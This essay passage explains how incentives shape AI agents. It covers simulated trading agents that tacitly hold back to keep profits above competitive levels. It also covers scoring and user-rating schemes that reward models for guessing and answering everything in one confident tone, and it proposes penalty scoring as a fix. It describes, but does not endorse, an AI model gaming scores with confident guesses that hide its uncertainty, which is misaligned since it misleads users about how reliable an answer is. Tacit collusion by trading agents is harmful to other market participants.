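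In financial markets, learning agents can learn to trade cautiously. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that learn by trial and error and found that they could sustain higher profits than competition would allow, without any agreement or intention to collude. When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore information, the traders hold back because a suspicious price movement would set off a period of aggressive trading.

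In other markets, the restraint comes from a flaw in how the traders learn. For example, an aggressive order might earn either 3 or −1 with equal probability, while a cautious order always earns 0.8. The aggressive order earns more on average, but a trader who loses money on the first attempt may never try it again and so never learn this. Itay Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the traders settle into a pattern that is not aggressive, "and in the long run, it's good for them".

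This bias benefits traders as a group but not the individual trader that has it. In the simplified market, two speculators who under-react to their information by a quarter earn 0.25 each, while two accurate ones earn 0.236 each. But if one of the biased traders switched to reacting accurately, it would earn 0.281, even if nobody noticed the change. Competition between different learning methods should therefore remove the bias. It can last if all traders learn the same way, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may share their errors.

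### Overconfidence that needs no rival

Competition between AI developers could also favour overconfident models for reasons unrelated to commitment. Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and 70 on average if it guesses. Developers who want a high score, and users who choose models by their scores, will favour the model that guesses.

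The test rewards guessing, not overestimating the chance of being right. A model could guess while keeping an accurate estimate of that chance, just as an animal can claim food often without overrating its strength. But if developers train a model to answer everything in the same confident tone, its users cannot tell which answers are guesses.

User ratings can also favour confident answers over cautious ones, just as confident advisers sell more advice. Suppose users always rate a cautious answer 4, and rate a confident answer 5 unless they find out that it is wrong, in which case they rate it 1. If 70 per cent of a model's confident answers are right and users check one in ten, its confident answers average 4.88. If users checked every answer, that average would fall to 3.8, below the rating for cautious answers.

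Better scoring can correct both problems. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer removes the gain from guessing in the example, and a larger deduction makes guessing lower the score on average. Neither change would affect the stubborn negotiator, whose opponents give way because they already judge it correctly.
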